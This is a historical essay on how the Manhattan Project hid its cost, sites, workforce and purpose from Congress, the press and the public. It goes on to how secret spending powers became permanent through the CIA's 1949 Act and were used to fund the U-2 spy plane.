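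How much Truman learned is less clear. Pry says that even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, and that Truman learned of it only when Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Stimson briefed him as the new president. The claim about the Vice President is too broad, because Henry Wallace, who held the office until January 1945, had belonged to the small group that set policy for the bomb in 1942. It is also hard to see how Truman could have given up an inquiry into something he had never heard of. Pry presumably means that nobody had told Truman what the plants were for.

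Wellerstein disagrees even with that narrower claim. He writes that Truman came to partly understand the project's goal while he was a senator and, according to David McCullough's biography, told a constituent about it. He also says Truman spent years trying to audit the project, whereas Pry describes an inquiry that Truman dropped when Stimson asked him to.

These accounts are partly compatible. A senator could have learned the general purpose of the Hanford plant from an acquaintance or a talkative official and still have known nothing about how the bomb worked, how much it cost or when it would be ready. Truman would still have needed the full briefing in April 1945, as Pry says. If McCullough is right about the constituent, Truman knew something before then, which puts him somewhere between the seven leaders and the members who knew only that there was a secret.

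Wellerstein suggests Truman's leak may have justified Bush's and Roosevelt's fear of Congress. But as far as these accounts show, the War Department had never briefed Truman about the bomb or asked him to promise silence about it. His leak is evidence that a curious senator might talk if he found out on his own. Rayburn's story about the reporter is better evidence that briefing a member was dangerous.

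Truman's committee could embarrass the War Department but did not vote on the Army's funding, so Stimson could turn it away by asking for its trust. The next man to ask was on the Appropriations Committee, which did vote on that funding.

### Albert Engel demands an answer

Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, sat on the House subcommittee that handled military appropriations. He often turned up at Army sites to look for waste, and according to Thomas's memoir he paid for the trips himself. Edmondson says Engel realized something was happening at Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him visit and would not say why.

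About a year before Patterson's memo, he first insisted on going, because he wanted to find out whether the stories of waste were true. Patterson talked him out of it "at least for the time being".

In February 1945 the Army's shortage of money gave Engel another opportunity. About two weeks before his memo, Patterson asked the House Deficiencies Subcommittee, which handled requests for extra money during the year, for permission to move funds into Expediting Production. He refused to answer some of the subcommittee's questions, and it did not object. But a few days before the memo, John Taber of New York, one of its members, told Patterson that Engel was very angry about the refusal to give details, and suggested a meeting.

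The meeting took place in Taber's office on Saturday, February 24. Patterson brought Groves and a colleague named Madigan. Richard Wigglesworth, who also sat on the Deficiencies Subcommittee, joined Taber and Engel. Engel mentioned a letter he had written to Stimson, and Patterson replied that it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. Patterson also pointed out that Stimson had already discussed the project with the Speaker and the other leaders.

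Patterson then described the project in general terms. He had asked Congress for the money, but he told the congressmen that he did not know the project's nature. Groves, who was also in the room, could have explained it. Patterson may have been telling the truth, because the project's rules could keep even an Under Secretary from learning what he was paying for, or he may have been trying to end the questions.

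Instead, Patterson told them that Bush and other highly qualified men supported the project, and that some of the country's most capable industrial companies were building it under Groves, who worked on nothing else. The same appeal to reputation had worked with the party leaders a year earlier, but those leaders had also heard what the weapon was.

It did not satisfy Engel. He said that a member of the Appropriations Committee had a duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on. He told Patterson that he had already gone as far as he could and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

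Engel's threat was serious because the House was due to debate the Deficiencies Subcommittee's report the following Wednesday. The War Department could hold a hearing behind closed doors and keep the discussion out of the transcript, but it couldn't control a debate on the House floor. If Engel asked there why the government had spent $1.2 billion on something its Under Secretary couldn't describe, reporters would ask too. Patterson told Stimson that they had to decide by Tuesday night.

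Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson called "most friendly", suggested a compromise. The department could show Engel a rough breakdown of costs, with separate amounts for land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Engel indicated this might be enough, but he still very much wanted to visit the Tennessee site. Patterson recommended that Stimson agree, and staff were already preparing the paper.

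The breakdown would have helped Engel check for waste. He knew what Army housing and roads ought to cost because he spent a good deal of time looking at them, and much of the conversation in Taber's office had been about such ordinary things. He would have learned almost nothing about the bomb from the breakdown, but the figure for industrial facilities was more sensitive than the others. From a very large sum there, Engel could have inferred that the housing and roads served an enormous factory, and he could then have asked what the factory made. When Patterson described the paper he wanted to show Engel, he listed "land, housing, roads, etc." and did not mention industrial facilities, though he may only have been abbreviating.

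### Where the memo and the official history differ

In the National Counterintelligence Center's somewhat different account, Engel visited Patterson on February 24 and objected to the department's request for fiscal 1946. Patterson wrote that he had gone to Taber's office himself and that the request was for a transfer to cover an existing shortage. His account is the better evidence on both points, because he was there and wrote it the next day.

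The sources also differ slightly on the date of Engel's earlier attempt. Patterson wrote that it had happened a year earlier, which would be about February 1944, while the official history puts it in late 1943. Patterson may have been rounding.

The official history also describes a meeting that may have taken place after the memo was written. Stimson wanted help from the House leaders, but Rayburn was away, so he turned to Taber. The two met with Engel and persuaded him not to object on the floor in return for a promised visit to some of the project's "outside installations". The official history does not mention the cost breakdown. Stimson may have shown it to Engel at this meeting, or he may have found that only a visit would satisfy him. Patterson had expected the breakdown to satisfy Engel only for a while.

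### Five congressmen at Oak Ridge

In his memo Patterson had also recommended a larger concession, which was for Stimson to ask the congressional leaders and the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees about sending two senators and two representatives to the two main sites. The leaders would choose people of outstanding discretion. The visitors could then tell their colleagues that they had seen something real, while the Army controlled what they saw.

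Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge on April 10 to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen". Roosevelt had approved a visit by congressmen, but he died two days later, and the Army postponed it until Truman, the new president, agreed. Truman's committee in the Senate had not been allowed to inspect Hanford.

In May, Rayburn helped choose five members of the House Appropriations Committee: Clarence Cannon, the chairman, George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. They spent two days at Oak Ridge with Groves and the officer who ran the site. They came back convinced that the Army had spent the money well, and ready to support its request for fiscal 1946. Groves later wrote that the congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson, who has compared some of Groves's claims with other records, advises treating his claims with skepticism. She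 found no record of what Engel thought.

In February, Engel had been able to threaten the project because he had not been let in on the secret and had made no promises about it. By the end of May, he had seen the plants as the Army's guest, which gave him a share of the responsibility for keeping quiet about them. The Army did not have to prove to him that the bomb would work, because he had mainly complained about waste and could inspect roads, houses and factories without anyone explaining the physics. No senators made a comparable trip until after Japan surrendered, when a group toured Hanford.

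### Who knew before Hiroshima

In 1945 Congress had 531 members, 435 in the House and 96 in the Senate. The table groups them by what officials or their own leaders told them before the first bomb fell in August.

| What they heard | Members | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| That the project was building an atomic bomb | Rayburn, McCormack, Martin, Barkley, White, Thomas and Bridges | Strong. The official history names all seven and describes both briefings. |
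| That a large and expensive secret project existed | Engel, Taber, Wigglesworth, Cannon, Mahon and Snyder, along with other members of two House subcommittees and some appropriators who heard from their leaders | Strong for the six names, weaker for the total. Patterson did not list who attended the closed sessions. |
| Nothing | Most of the rest, probably about 500 | An estimate, made by subtracting the other groups. |

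The middle group is the hardest to count. If each of the two House subcommittees had about ten members, which is only a guess, the group would number somewhere in the twenties. Tydings would add one more if his memory was accurate, and other senators may have been with him. The five who went to Oak Ridge saw far more than anyone else in this group, and Groves or Stimson may have told them what the plants were for. The official history describes what the congressmen inspected and concluded, but not what they heard about the plants' purpose.

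As a senator, Truman doesn't fit neatly into any row, because whatever he knew about the weapon did not come from an official briefing. Some of the 500 or so members in the last row had heard from constituents at Oak Ridge or Hanford about the fences, the crowded housing and the thousands of new jobs. Most members accepted their leaders' assurance that the work was secret and necessary, and voted for the bills.

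## 1942–1945: Hiding the sites, the workforce and the contractors

Constituents could tell Congress about the project because so many had worked on it. Wellerstein (2013) counted them in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, using a formerly secret personnel report. The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, and by the end of 1946 they had hired about 610,000. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of those hires came before the end of the war, though both hiring totals count a person once for each time they were hired.

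High turnover made secrecy harder. If the contractors hired 485,000 people and never employed many more than 125,000 at once, about 360,000 had left by August 1945. In an average month, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford and 17 percent of those at Oak Ridge quit or lost their jobs. Few of them knew any physics, but they could all describe an enormous factory in a remote place. Every worker signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum, but the Army had no practical way to watch so many people after they left.

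### Taking the land

The Army had to move residents out before it could build at Oak Ridge or Hanford. In late 1942 it acquired about 59,000 acres near Knoxville, Tennessee, for Oak Ridge and removed relatively few families, according to Atomic Archive. The Hanford site was much larger, at about 670 square miles, and had three small towns and about 1,500 residents.

Groves commissioned a secret history of the project in late 1944, and the Department of Energy now has all thirty-six volumes online as the *Manhattan District History*. The volume on the Hanford land comes from the Army engineer district that ran the project. The Secretary of War ordered the purchase of the land on February 8, 1943, and a federal judge granted possession two weeks later. By March 11, landowners were organizing against the Army. In May they and their lawyers attacked the War Department at an open hearing in federal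 court, and in October a jury began hearing the first case over the land's value. At the end of 1946, 237 of these cases were still unsettled.

The Army could not tell landowners why it needed their farms, so a rumor spread among them that the government was abusing its powers to take the land for Du Pont, a private chemical company. Du Pont was the main contractor at Hanford, but the land was not for its private business. Because of secrecy, nobody contradicted the rumor, and it worked somewhat like a cover story, though an unplanned one. The District later listed it among the causes of the very high prices the Army paid some owners.

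### Asking other agencies for copper, power and trains

The project also needed scarce materials and factory time, which another government agency, the War Production Board, controlled. The Board allocated them mainly through priority ratings, which determined whose order a manufacturer filled first. Roosevelt wanted the bomb to come before everything else, but a top rating for the whole project would have shown clerks and suppliers all over the country that something extraordinary was going on.

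In July 1942 the project took a priority rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction. According to the Manhattan District (1947), the rating obscured the importance of the work but was often too low to get orders delivered. Early in 1943 the District wanted $5 million worth of equipment from General Electric and learned that 80 percent of the company's orders already had the higher AA-1 rating.

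The project kept its ordinary rating, and the highest one, AAA, was reserved for individual purchases that needed it. The Board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating, which the District could not give without revealing too much. The Board therefore let the District's liaison officer in Washington approve the ratings alone and report each one within 24 hours. No other program had this authority. By March 1946, the officer had used it for more than $77 million of orders, about 4 percent of the project's cost.

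Even so, anyone who added up the reports could see how important the District was. Between October 1944 and February 1945 it placed $9 million in AAA orders, 41 percent of the national total and nearly twice as much as the rest of the Army.

Some requests were unusual enough to attract attention whatever their rating. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge needed huge magnet coils, and making them from copper would have cut into the production of artillery shells. The District asked the Treasury for silver instead, at first about 6,000 tons and eventually 14,700. A few other war plants had borrowed silver, but in very small amounts. The Under Secretary of the Treasury agreed after the War Department promised to guard the metal. In September 1944 the War Production Board ordered the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that supplied Hanford's electricity, to serve the site before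 any other customer in an emergency, whatever its contracts required, but no such emergency occurred.

Officials who had not heard of the project sometimes got in its way. During the winter of 1944–45, the government several times stopped nonessential rail traffic in the eastern half of the country. A blanket exemption for the project would have revealed too much, so District staff had to report each delayed railroad car separately and have the Army tell the railroads to move it. Natural gas also ran short that winter. Officials ranked factories to decide which to cut off first, and they misranked several of the project's suppliers because nobody had told them whom those factories supplied. The District found seven such companies and asked for new inspections.

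Secrecy caused confusion at the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago, which made transformers. In the spring of 1944 the company had more than a hundred AAA-rated orders from different parts of the project, and each customer insisted that its job was the most important in the war. The government office that supervised the plant knew nothing about the ratings.

By May 1945 the Board was naming the project in its paperwork. It sent local committees a restricted bulletin to guide them on which factories should get workers first, and ranked the "Manhattan District Project" above everything else, including aircraft carriers. The bulletin also covered coal mining and leather tanning. The Board told committee chairmen to check with the Army before giving a factory the top rating, but did not tell them what the project made.

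### Telling each worker as little as possible

The District compartmentalized everyday work as well as briefings. Where possible, supervisors organized employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work, according to the National Counterintelligence Center.

The same policy applied to blueprints and equipment. The District divided the blueprints of its plants so that nobody who worked from one part could learn much about the whole. It told commercial firms not to make and assemble an item in the same place. When the plants were ready to start, managers had to split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. A plant's sole supplier of a chemical could have worked out roughly how big the plant was and perhaps what it made.

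An order can be split among suppliers only if several firms can fill it. Thordarson received so many of the project's orders because no other company in the country could match the quality of its products. The District could divide the orders among different buyers, but the orders all went to one factory, whose managers could see them together.

Officials usually didn't tell plant workers what they were making, but at the electromagnetic plant they gave employees a plausible, false explanation of the process and the product. Officials warned them that they were being told this only so they could do their jobs. Operators who had been told nothing might have tried to guess, and the false explanation gave them an answer to believe.

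Scientists needed to know more than plant workers, so the District regulated what they could tell each other. In June 1943 Groves met with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that helped the work at both. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and excluded several subjects, including the production piles and development timetables. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss them in person.

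Code names protected letters and conversations that outsiders might read or overhear. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and Compton traveled and corresponded as A. H. Comas. The project's name also revealed little. Army engineer districts took their names from their location, and this one started in an office on Broadway in New York. Wellerstein notes that the name became useful cover once the main work moved to Tennessee.

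### Contractors and their stock filings

Thousands of private firms had contracts with the District, and each had its own letters, job advertisements and visitors. Security officials advised on how secret each contract should be, inspected how firms stored documents, and collected or protected the secret papers when a contract ended.

They also reviewed the stock registration statements that contractors filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company generally has to file one before selling new stock to the public. The statement describes the company's business and finances, and investors can read it. An honest description could have endangered the project's secrecy. It might have shown, for example, that a valve manufacturer had just sold nearly all its output to one Army district, which would have interested foreign agents as well as investors.

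The National Counterintelligence Center mentions these reviews only in passing, as one of several activities in which leaks were likely, and gives no example of a statement that officials changed. The reviews show that the District expected leaks through a company's routine legal paperwork as well as through its employees. The contractors had an advantage, because the government that required them to publish information also wanted the secret kept, so a firm with a difficult filing could ask the Army what to do.

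### What newspapers could print

The government had no general power to censor American newspapers during the war, so it relied on a voluntary code under which editors and broadcasters agreed to avoid certain subjects. In February 1943 Bush proposed adding atomic energy to the code. Groves and the Army's intelligence chief, General George Strong, worried that this might do more harm than good, probably because a list of forbidden words would show every editor in the country which words mattered.

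Nathaniel Howard, a former newspaper editor who worked at the Office of Censorship, persuaded them that there was no other way. On June 28, 1943, the office asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or the military use of radioactive materials, heavy water or cyclotrons. It also listed eight elements, including uranium, plutonium and thorium. An editor who knew some chemistry could have guessed a good deal from that list. The project's own staff, some of them from the Women's Army Corps, read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines to find anything published despite the request.

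The censors let local papers mention Oak Ridge and Hanford. They pointed out that complete silence about the evictions and court cases at Hanford would attract more attention than ordinary coverage. Papers in the region could report on these as long as they did not reveal why the Army wanted the land or that Hanford was connected with other sites. Los Alamos was small, remote and under military control, so the Army tried to keep all mention of it out of the press, and began censoring residents' mail in late 1943.

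The system failed several times around then. The columnist's story about the Truman Committee's interest in Hanford ran in the *Washington Post* and, on the same day, in Spokane, near the site. The wire services soon picked it up. At almost the same time, several Tennessee newspapers quoted Brigadier General Thomas Frazier, who ran the state's draft, on secret work at the Clinton Engineer Works, the Army's name for Oak Ridge. Frazier named the plant and said its product "possibly might be the one to end the war". He may have heard of it because draft officials handled requests to keep key workers out of the Army.

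Frazier's remark was more dangerous than the *Post*'s report because he said the Army was building a decisive weapon. The *Post* reported only that the Army was building something expensive, which anyone near Hanford could see. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they spread widely. Another wartime press report, described by the Nuclear Museum, correctly gave the name and location of a secret city, identified Oppenheimer as its director, and hinted that people there were making explosives.

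### Leaks and rumors

The project's investigators handled more than 1,500 leaks of secret information, as well as about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. These figures come from the security volume of the project's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. The employee responsible was usually reprimanded, warned about the Espionage Act and told not to do it again.

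The 1,500 cases amount to about one for every 320 of the roughly 485,000 hires. That ratio is an uncertain measure of how well people kept the secret, because it also depends on how hard investigators looked and leaves out conversations that no informant reported. Investigators looked very hard, even at sermons. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235 and compared it with the much greater power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

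The sermons were possible because physicists had discussed uranium openly before the war. In a February 1942 letter reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush explained that the press had already speculated so much that he could not keep the subject as secret as he would like. A scientist who knew the prewar research and then heard about a giant plant in Tennessee could make the connection. In early 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit to the United States asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Groves's staff searched for a leak, but the visitors said they had worked it out themselves.

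People could also learn the project's purpose through rumor. When Engel wrote to Stimson in February 1945 to demand information, he reported hearing that Conant and other scientists had sold Roosevelt on a plan for "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin. He had therefore heard roughly the truth before he met Patterson the next day, but he called the stories fantastic. His disbelief protected the secret almost as well as if he had never heard them.

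### Soviet spies

The project's investigators found no espionage against it by Japan or by Germany, the enemy the Army worried about most. The Soviet Union, an American ally, spied on it more successfully. By February 1943, American agents knew that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to members of the Communist Party, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them.

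The next year, a scientist at the same laboratory gave Soviet officials information about the pile process. A Soviet engineer in Chicago obtained considerable technical information from several of Compton's employees before the FBI discovered him in April 1944. One of those employees, a reserve officer, took secret material with him when the Army sent him to northern Canada, and security officials recovered it from his baggage.

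These successes apparently made the investigators overconfident. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) published a previously secret page of the official history, written in 1944. The history's writers believed that quick action in each case had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. They were proud of their undercover work, which included one agent who spent over two years as a hotel clerk.

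The project's agents had missed the most damaging spies, who worked at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, learned much of the bomb's technical design there and gave it to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, supplied data on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the plutonium with explosives. According to the Department of Energy, Hall's data added to and confirmed what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, also stole secrets. The agents knew nothing of the spying at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945, and British authorities did not arrest Fuchs until early 1950.

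Compartmentalization could do little to stop Fuchs, because he needed to know the secrets he stole to do his job. It worked best against people at the edge of the project, such as a pipe fitter or a supplier, who could each reveal only a little. Los Alamos was also less strict than the rest of the project. In June 1943 Oppenheimer wrote its policy for sharing information, trying to compromise between Groves's rules and the free exchange most scientists wanted.

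The investigators who found no German spies also missed at least three Soviet spies at Los Alamos, which weakens their evidence about Germany. But no German spy comparable to Fuchs appears in the later record, so they were probably right about Germany.

### Did compartmentalization delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the research in 1939, told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had seriously delayed the bomb. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. According to Szilard, scientists had failed to realize that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs because different people held the facts that would have shown it.

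Szilard described the mistake in enough detail to check when the delay would have occurred. A report that Roosevelt approved in June 1942 stated that any of four methods might produce the explosive, so the project's leaders had noticed the possibility by then. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants in December 1942. Eighteen months earlier, in June 1941, the Army did not yet have any part in the project. If Szilard was right, the fault lay with the civilian committee that ran the research, which had adopted strict compartmentalization in 1940, and not with Groves.

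There were other reasons for a slow start. The United States was not at war in June 1941, and Fermi, who knew as much about the subject as anyone, had thought a bomb unlikely the year before. Szilard blamed compartmentalization, but he offered no evidence that separates its effect from theirs. On another occasion he complained that compartmentalization was not very successful because significant matters gradually leaked through, which makes it a little harder to believe that it hid a crucial fact for a year and a half.

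Groves believed the opposite. He wrote that his rule "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting", since the project existed to produce a weapon and not to satisfy scientists' curiosity. He gave no figures and had nothing to compare the project with. The Army built the bomb in under three years, but it had almost unlimited money and first claim on the country's factories, so we can infer little about the rule from the project's speed.

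The people best placed to judge mostly thought Groves's rules were too strict. In December 1942 Compton suggested exempting more senior people from compartmentalization, because he feared it was delaying solutions to problems with the bomb. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos was not liberal enough. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month and compared working under the policy to having "three hands tied behind your back". These complaints date from the war, when the three men still hoped to change the rules, and they are better evidence than anything Szilard or Groves said afterward, though none includes an estimate of the delay.

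James Franck, another physicist on the project, thought both sides had a point. In September 1945 he said the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but that secrecy had wasted talent and "precious time". This is probably the fairest judgment, since the rules plainly did the project some harm, but nobody has shown that they delayed it by eighteen months. In purchasing, where the District kept careful records, the harm seems to have been modest. The District recorded no delay from the rail embargoes, though its staff had every reason to present their work favorably.

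### The existence, the purpose and the amount

The Army hid the connection between the two big sites, but it never hid their existence from the people around them. It went to court for the Hanford land two weeks after deciding to take it, and anyone in the region could read about it from then on. A family evicted from White Bluffs, near Hanford, had no reason to think about the other site, in Tennessee, and the censors let newspapers print almost anything except the link between the two. Senior contractors and scientists knew they were working on the country's most urgent job, and by 1945 so did officials on local production committees, but most of the public learned that there was a single project only after Hiroshima.

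Keeping the sites separate also hid the total cost. The *Post* columnist put Hanford at half a billion dollars, which was close to the roughly $400 million the Army had spent there by the end of 1945. Someone who could see a factory could estimate its cost, but to estimate the cost of the bomb, he would also have needed to know that the same project was paying for Oak Ridge, which cost three times as much.

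The Army kept the plants' purpose from most of its workers and nearly all of the public for about three years, until August 1945. The leaks that came close to revealing it, such as Frazier's remark and Engel's rumors, either disappeared quickly or sounded too unlikely to believe. Germany apparently never found out what the plants were for. But the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco was receiving information from Berkeley by February 1943, a year before Stimson told the Speaker of the House about the project.

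## 1946–1982: Secret spending becomes permanent in the United States and Britain

The wartime government hid the bomb's cost with temporary laws and the help of a few congressmen. Diplomats and spies had long used a simpler method. In 1793 Congress let the President or the Secretary of State account for some foreign spending with a signed certificate, which gave the amount but not the purpose. *Confidential Funds* (1953), written by the CIA's lawyers, traces the practice from 1793 to the Second World War. In 1944 the chairman of a House subcommittee reminded General William Donovan, who ran the Office of Strategic Services, that an official with such funds could spend large sums on his certificate "and account to no one".

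Edmondson told Statecraft that the journalist Tim Weiner dates the black budget from the "Expediting Production" clause of the same year. The certificate is a century and a half older. On its own, it can hide what a secret service buys but not how much money the service has, because Congress still votes the fund under a heading that anyone can read. The Army had hidden far larger sums under other headings, but without a certificate, so an auditor could still ask what it had bought. In 1949 Congress permanently gave the CIA both methods.

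### A member of Congress asks for an audit

The Office of Strategic Services closed in the autumn of 1945, and the War Department kept the office's spies on in a new Strategic Services Unit. On August 2, 1946, the General Accounting Office warned intelligence officials that a member of Congress, whom it did not name, wanted it to audit the unit. *Memorandum for the Record* (1946), by Colonel E. K. Wright of the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's immediate predecessor, lists the steps officials took "in order to counter any such move".

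They first telephoned General Richards of the War Department, evidently the budget officer who had stood in for Marshall at the Senate briefing two years earlier. Wright also asked an aide to alert Patterson, who had become Secretary of War. Richards and Patterson had helped get funding for the bomb through Congress, and officials now turned to them to keep auditors away from intelligence funds.

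Lawyers then found that the unit had three kinds of money: ordinary vouchered funds, unvouchered funds that GAO could still audit, and completely confidential funds that GAO had no legal right to examine. Officials decided to give Richards an inventory of everything spent from the first two. He believed this information would let him stop any move to audit the confidential money.

The plan was shrewd because an auditor who gets complete answers about most of an organization's money has less reason to fight over the rest, and the congressman could be told that GAO had looked. Wright recorded what Richards expected but not whether the plan worked. The officials also learned from the episode how exposed they were. They had telephoned Richards and Patterson's office before their lawyers worked out which of the unit's funds an auditor could examine.

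GAO had also fought for the power to reject payments for atomic work. In 1946 Congress was writing a law to move the Manhattan Project's work from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. One draft let the Comptroller General, Lindsay Warren, who headed GAO, audit the commission's books but not disallow any payment that the commission had certified as necessary. Warren told a Senate committee that the clause was "a mockery and a fraud". He wanted to judge for himself what was necessary, because the draft let the people spending the money decide whether they had spent it properly. When Senator Harry Byrd said the committee had heard that Warren's own assistant general counsel approved the wording, Warren said this was absolutely incorrect. He reluctantly accepted that the commission might have some confidential funds. According to the CIA's lawyers, a congressional committee later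 found one case in which the commission had misused such funds.

### The 1949 Act, clause by clause

Congress created the CIA in 1947 without expressly giving it power to spend money in secret. The agency's lawyers wanted a separate law granting that power, and their drafts grew broader. An early version, the CIA's *Draft Appropriations Authorities*, let the Director certify spending on "objects of a confidential nature". By March 1948 the draft also covered "extraordinary" and "emergency" spending, though only with the approval of the National Security Council. The bill that went to the House floor a year later kept the wider wording but no longer required the council's approval.

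In 1946, Warren had objected to loose accounting for the bomb. When he reviewed the 1948 draft, which was at least as generous as the clause he had called a fraud, he wrote that it gave much wider authority than he would normally recommend. He did not object, partly because other countries might build a bomb. He argued that in an atomic age an enemy could seriously damage the country within hours, so the government had to obtain intelligence in every practicable way.

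The text reported to the House in February 1949, the U.S. House of Representatives' *A Bill* (1949), shows how the main clauses fitted together.

Section 6(a) allowed the CIA to receive money from any other government agency, or send money to one, if the Bureau of the Budget approved the sum. These transfers were exempt from any law "limiting or prohibiting transfers between appropriations". The CIA could then spend this money without regard to the limits on the appropriation it came from.

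If Congress voted $900 million for military aircraft and the CIA needed $40 million, the Air Force could, with the Bureau's approval, send the CIA that amount from the aircraft money. The CIA could then use it to rent an office in Vienna, while the published budget would still show $900 million for aircraft. The Army's wartime transfers had been subject to 10 percent limits, but the 1949 bill set no ceiling. To fund the bomb, the Army had also needed a title broad enough to cover a uranium plant. The CIA could draw on money voted under a narrow title because transferred money no longer had to be spent on its original purpose.

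Under the clause, the only outsider involved was the President's budget office, which had to approve the sum, as it had approved wartime transfers under Harold Smith. The rule remains in the U.S. Code's *General authorities of Agency*, which now names the Office of Management and Budget.

Section 7 exempted the CIA from laws that required agencies to publish their organization or their employees' names, titles, salaries and numbers. It also told the Budget Director to leave the CIA out of his reports to Congress on the size of government staffs. Without this section, a reader could have estimated the CIA's minimum budget by multiplying the number of employees by an average salary. Section 3 let the agency buy some goods without advertising for bids, much as the Expediting Production clause had done.

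Section 10(b) allowed the CIA to spend its money without following the laws and regulations that governed other federal spending. For confidential, extraordinary or emergency purposes, the agency would account for the spending "solely on the certificate of the Director", and GAO had to accept that certificate as a sufficient voucher.

The word "solely" mattered because earlier officials had payments disallowed after explaining too much. An auditor could not question a certificate that gave no details, but he could use any details an official included. In the early 1920s, a Secretary of State certified that he could not reveal the purpose of a $596.40 payment, but the voucher described the purpose in full, and the Comptroller General disallowed it. In 1932, another Secretary certified the fares of four travelers, including himself, on vouchers that named their ship, the *Vulcania*. The fares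 were disallowed too, because the ship was foreign and the law required officials to travel on American ones.

Ordinary departments had no such protection. GAO's lawyers held that the 1921 budget law let the agency inspect any department's books, with one exception for the State Department's confidential spending. Their opinion appears in the Congressional Record's *The Presiding Officer* (1959), in a dispute with the Air Force over an inspector's report on the ballistic missile program. The Air Force had to argue executive privilege to defend its refusal, whereas the CIA could just send a certificate.

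### Voting for it unexplained

The House committee that reported the bill had heard the reasons for each clause behind closed doors, and told the other members that it could not fully explain them for security reasons. Emanuel Celler of New York asked why the entire House could not hear what the committee had heard, then voted for the bill. Vito Marcantonio, also of New York, read aloud the sentence that freed the CIA from the spending laws and suggested that colleagues who had been cutting money for unemployment services should listen to it.

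Supporters answered that other agencies already had nearly every power in the bill. This was largely true, since the State Department had certificates and the wartime Army had made transfers, but the combination was new in peacetime. Transfers kept the CIA's budget from the public, and certificates let it spend money without showing its auditor what it bought. Together, they let the CIA keep both the amount and the purpose of its spending from nearly everyone.

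The agency's lawyers advised that "no one is empowered to look behind the certificate", but warned that Congress or a court might investigate anyway, and that this would be disastrous. They thought some congressmen would welcome an abuse as an excuse to cut the agency's money, so they wanted it to use vouchers wherever secrecy allowed. The Director could not read every bill, so he let a deputy settle confidential matters of up to $2,500 that the rules did not cover. The lawyers complained that staff sometimes used this arrangement for "charity" cases, in which a payment seemed fair but had no legal basis.

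Warren also kept some control over money spent through ordinary vouchers. This spending, which included staff pay, got closer scrutiny than covert operations did, roughly as Congress had intended. In 1951 the CIA argued that the Act let it give its employees a retroactive pay raise. Warren refused to allow it, because on that reading the agency could hand out bonuses whenever it had money left over.

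### A spy plane paid for from the Director's reserve

Within six years the CIA used these powers to build the U-2, a plane that could fly at about 70,000 feet. In November 1954 President Eisenhower approved a plan to photograph the Soviet Union from it. The CIA (1992) describes the project's origins in a history that it first issued in secret. CIA Director Allen Dulles chose his assistant Richard Bissell to run the project. When Bissell asked who would pay, Dulles answered, "That wasn't even mentioned. You'll have to work that out."

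On December 3 Bissell met senior Air Force officials at the Pentagon. They spent much of the meeting discussing how to divert engines to the project, because a separate contract for engines might have revealed it. The Air Force was already buying the same model for its bombers, tankers and fighters, and it promised to hand some over. When Bissell asked who would pay for the rest of the plane, nobody spoke and everyone looked at him.

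The CIA had a Contingency Reserve Fund for covert operations, which the Director could use if the President and the Budget Director agreed. Eisenhower approved $35 million from it in mid-December. Lockheed, the U-2's manufacturer, wanted $26 million for twenty planes, a two-seat trainer and spare parts, without engines. The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, said he could spend only $22.5 million on them, because the $35 million also had to cover cameras and life-support equipment. They agreed on $22.5 million, with a review if costs looked likely to exceed it. These figures come from a less censored copy of the CIA chapter *Developing the U-2*.

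Lockheed needed cash before the contract was ready. On February 21, 1955, Bissell wrote a $1.25 million check on a CIA account and mailed it to the home of Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's chief engineer on the project, according to Richelson (2013) in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*. He presumably wanted to keep the check away from the company's mailroom and ordinary bookkeepers. Lockheed and the CIA signed the contract nine days later.

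Besides avoiding GAO review, unvouchered money let the CIA go directly to Lockheed, so no losing bidders knew about the plane. It also let Lockheed buy most of its supplies without public bidding. Bissell kept the project's accounts separate from the CIA's regular ones and gave it its own contract and finance staff, so most of his colleagues had no reason to see its bills. He could commit up to $100,000 himself and needed Dulles's approval for anything larger.

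Johnson concealed the work inside Lockheed too. He took 25 engineers off other projects and could not tell their supervisors why. The supervisors could see that something was taking up staff, but they had no way to find out what without going to Johnson's superiors. Lockheed's senior managers had approved the plane, although they had first told Johnson to commit to nothing because the company was already busy. He won them over partly by reporting that the government was more or less drafting him.

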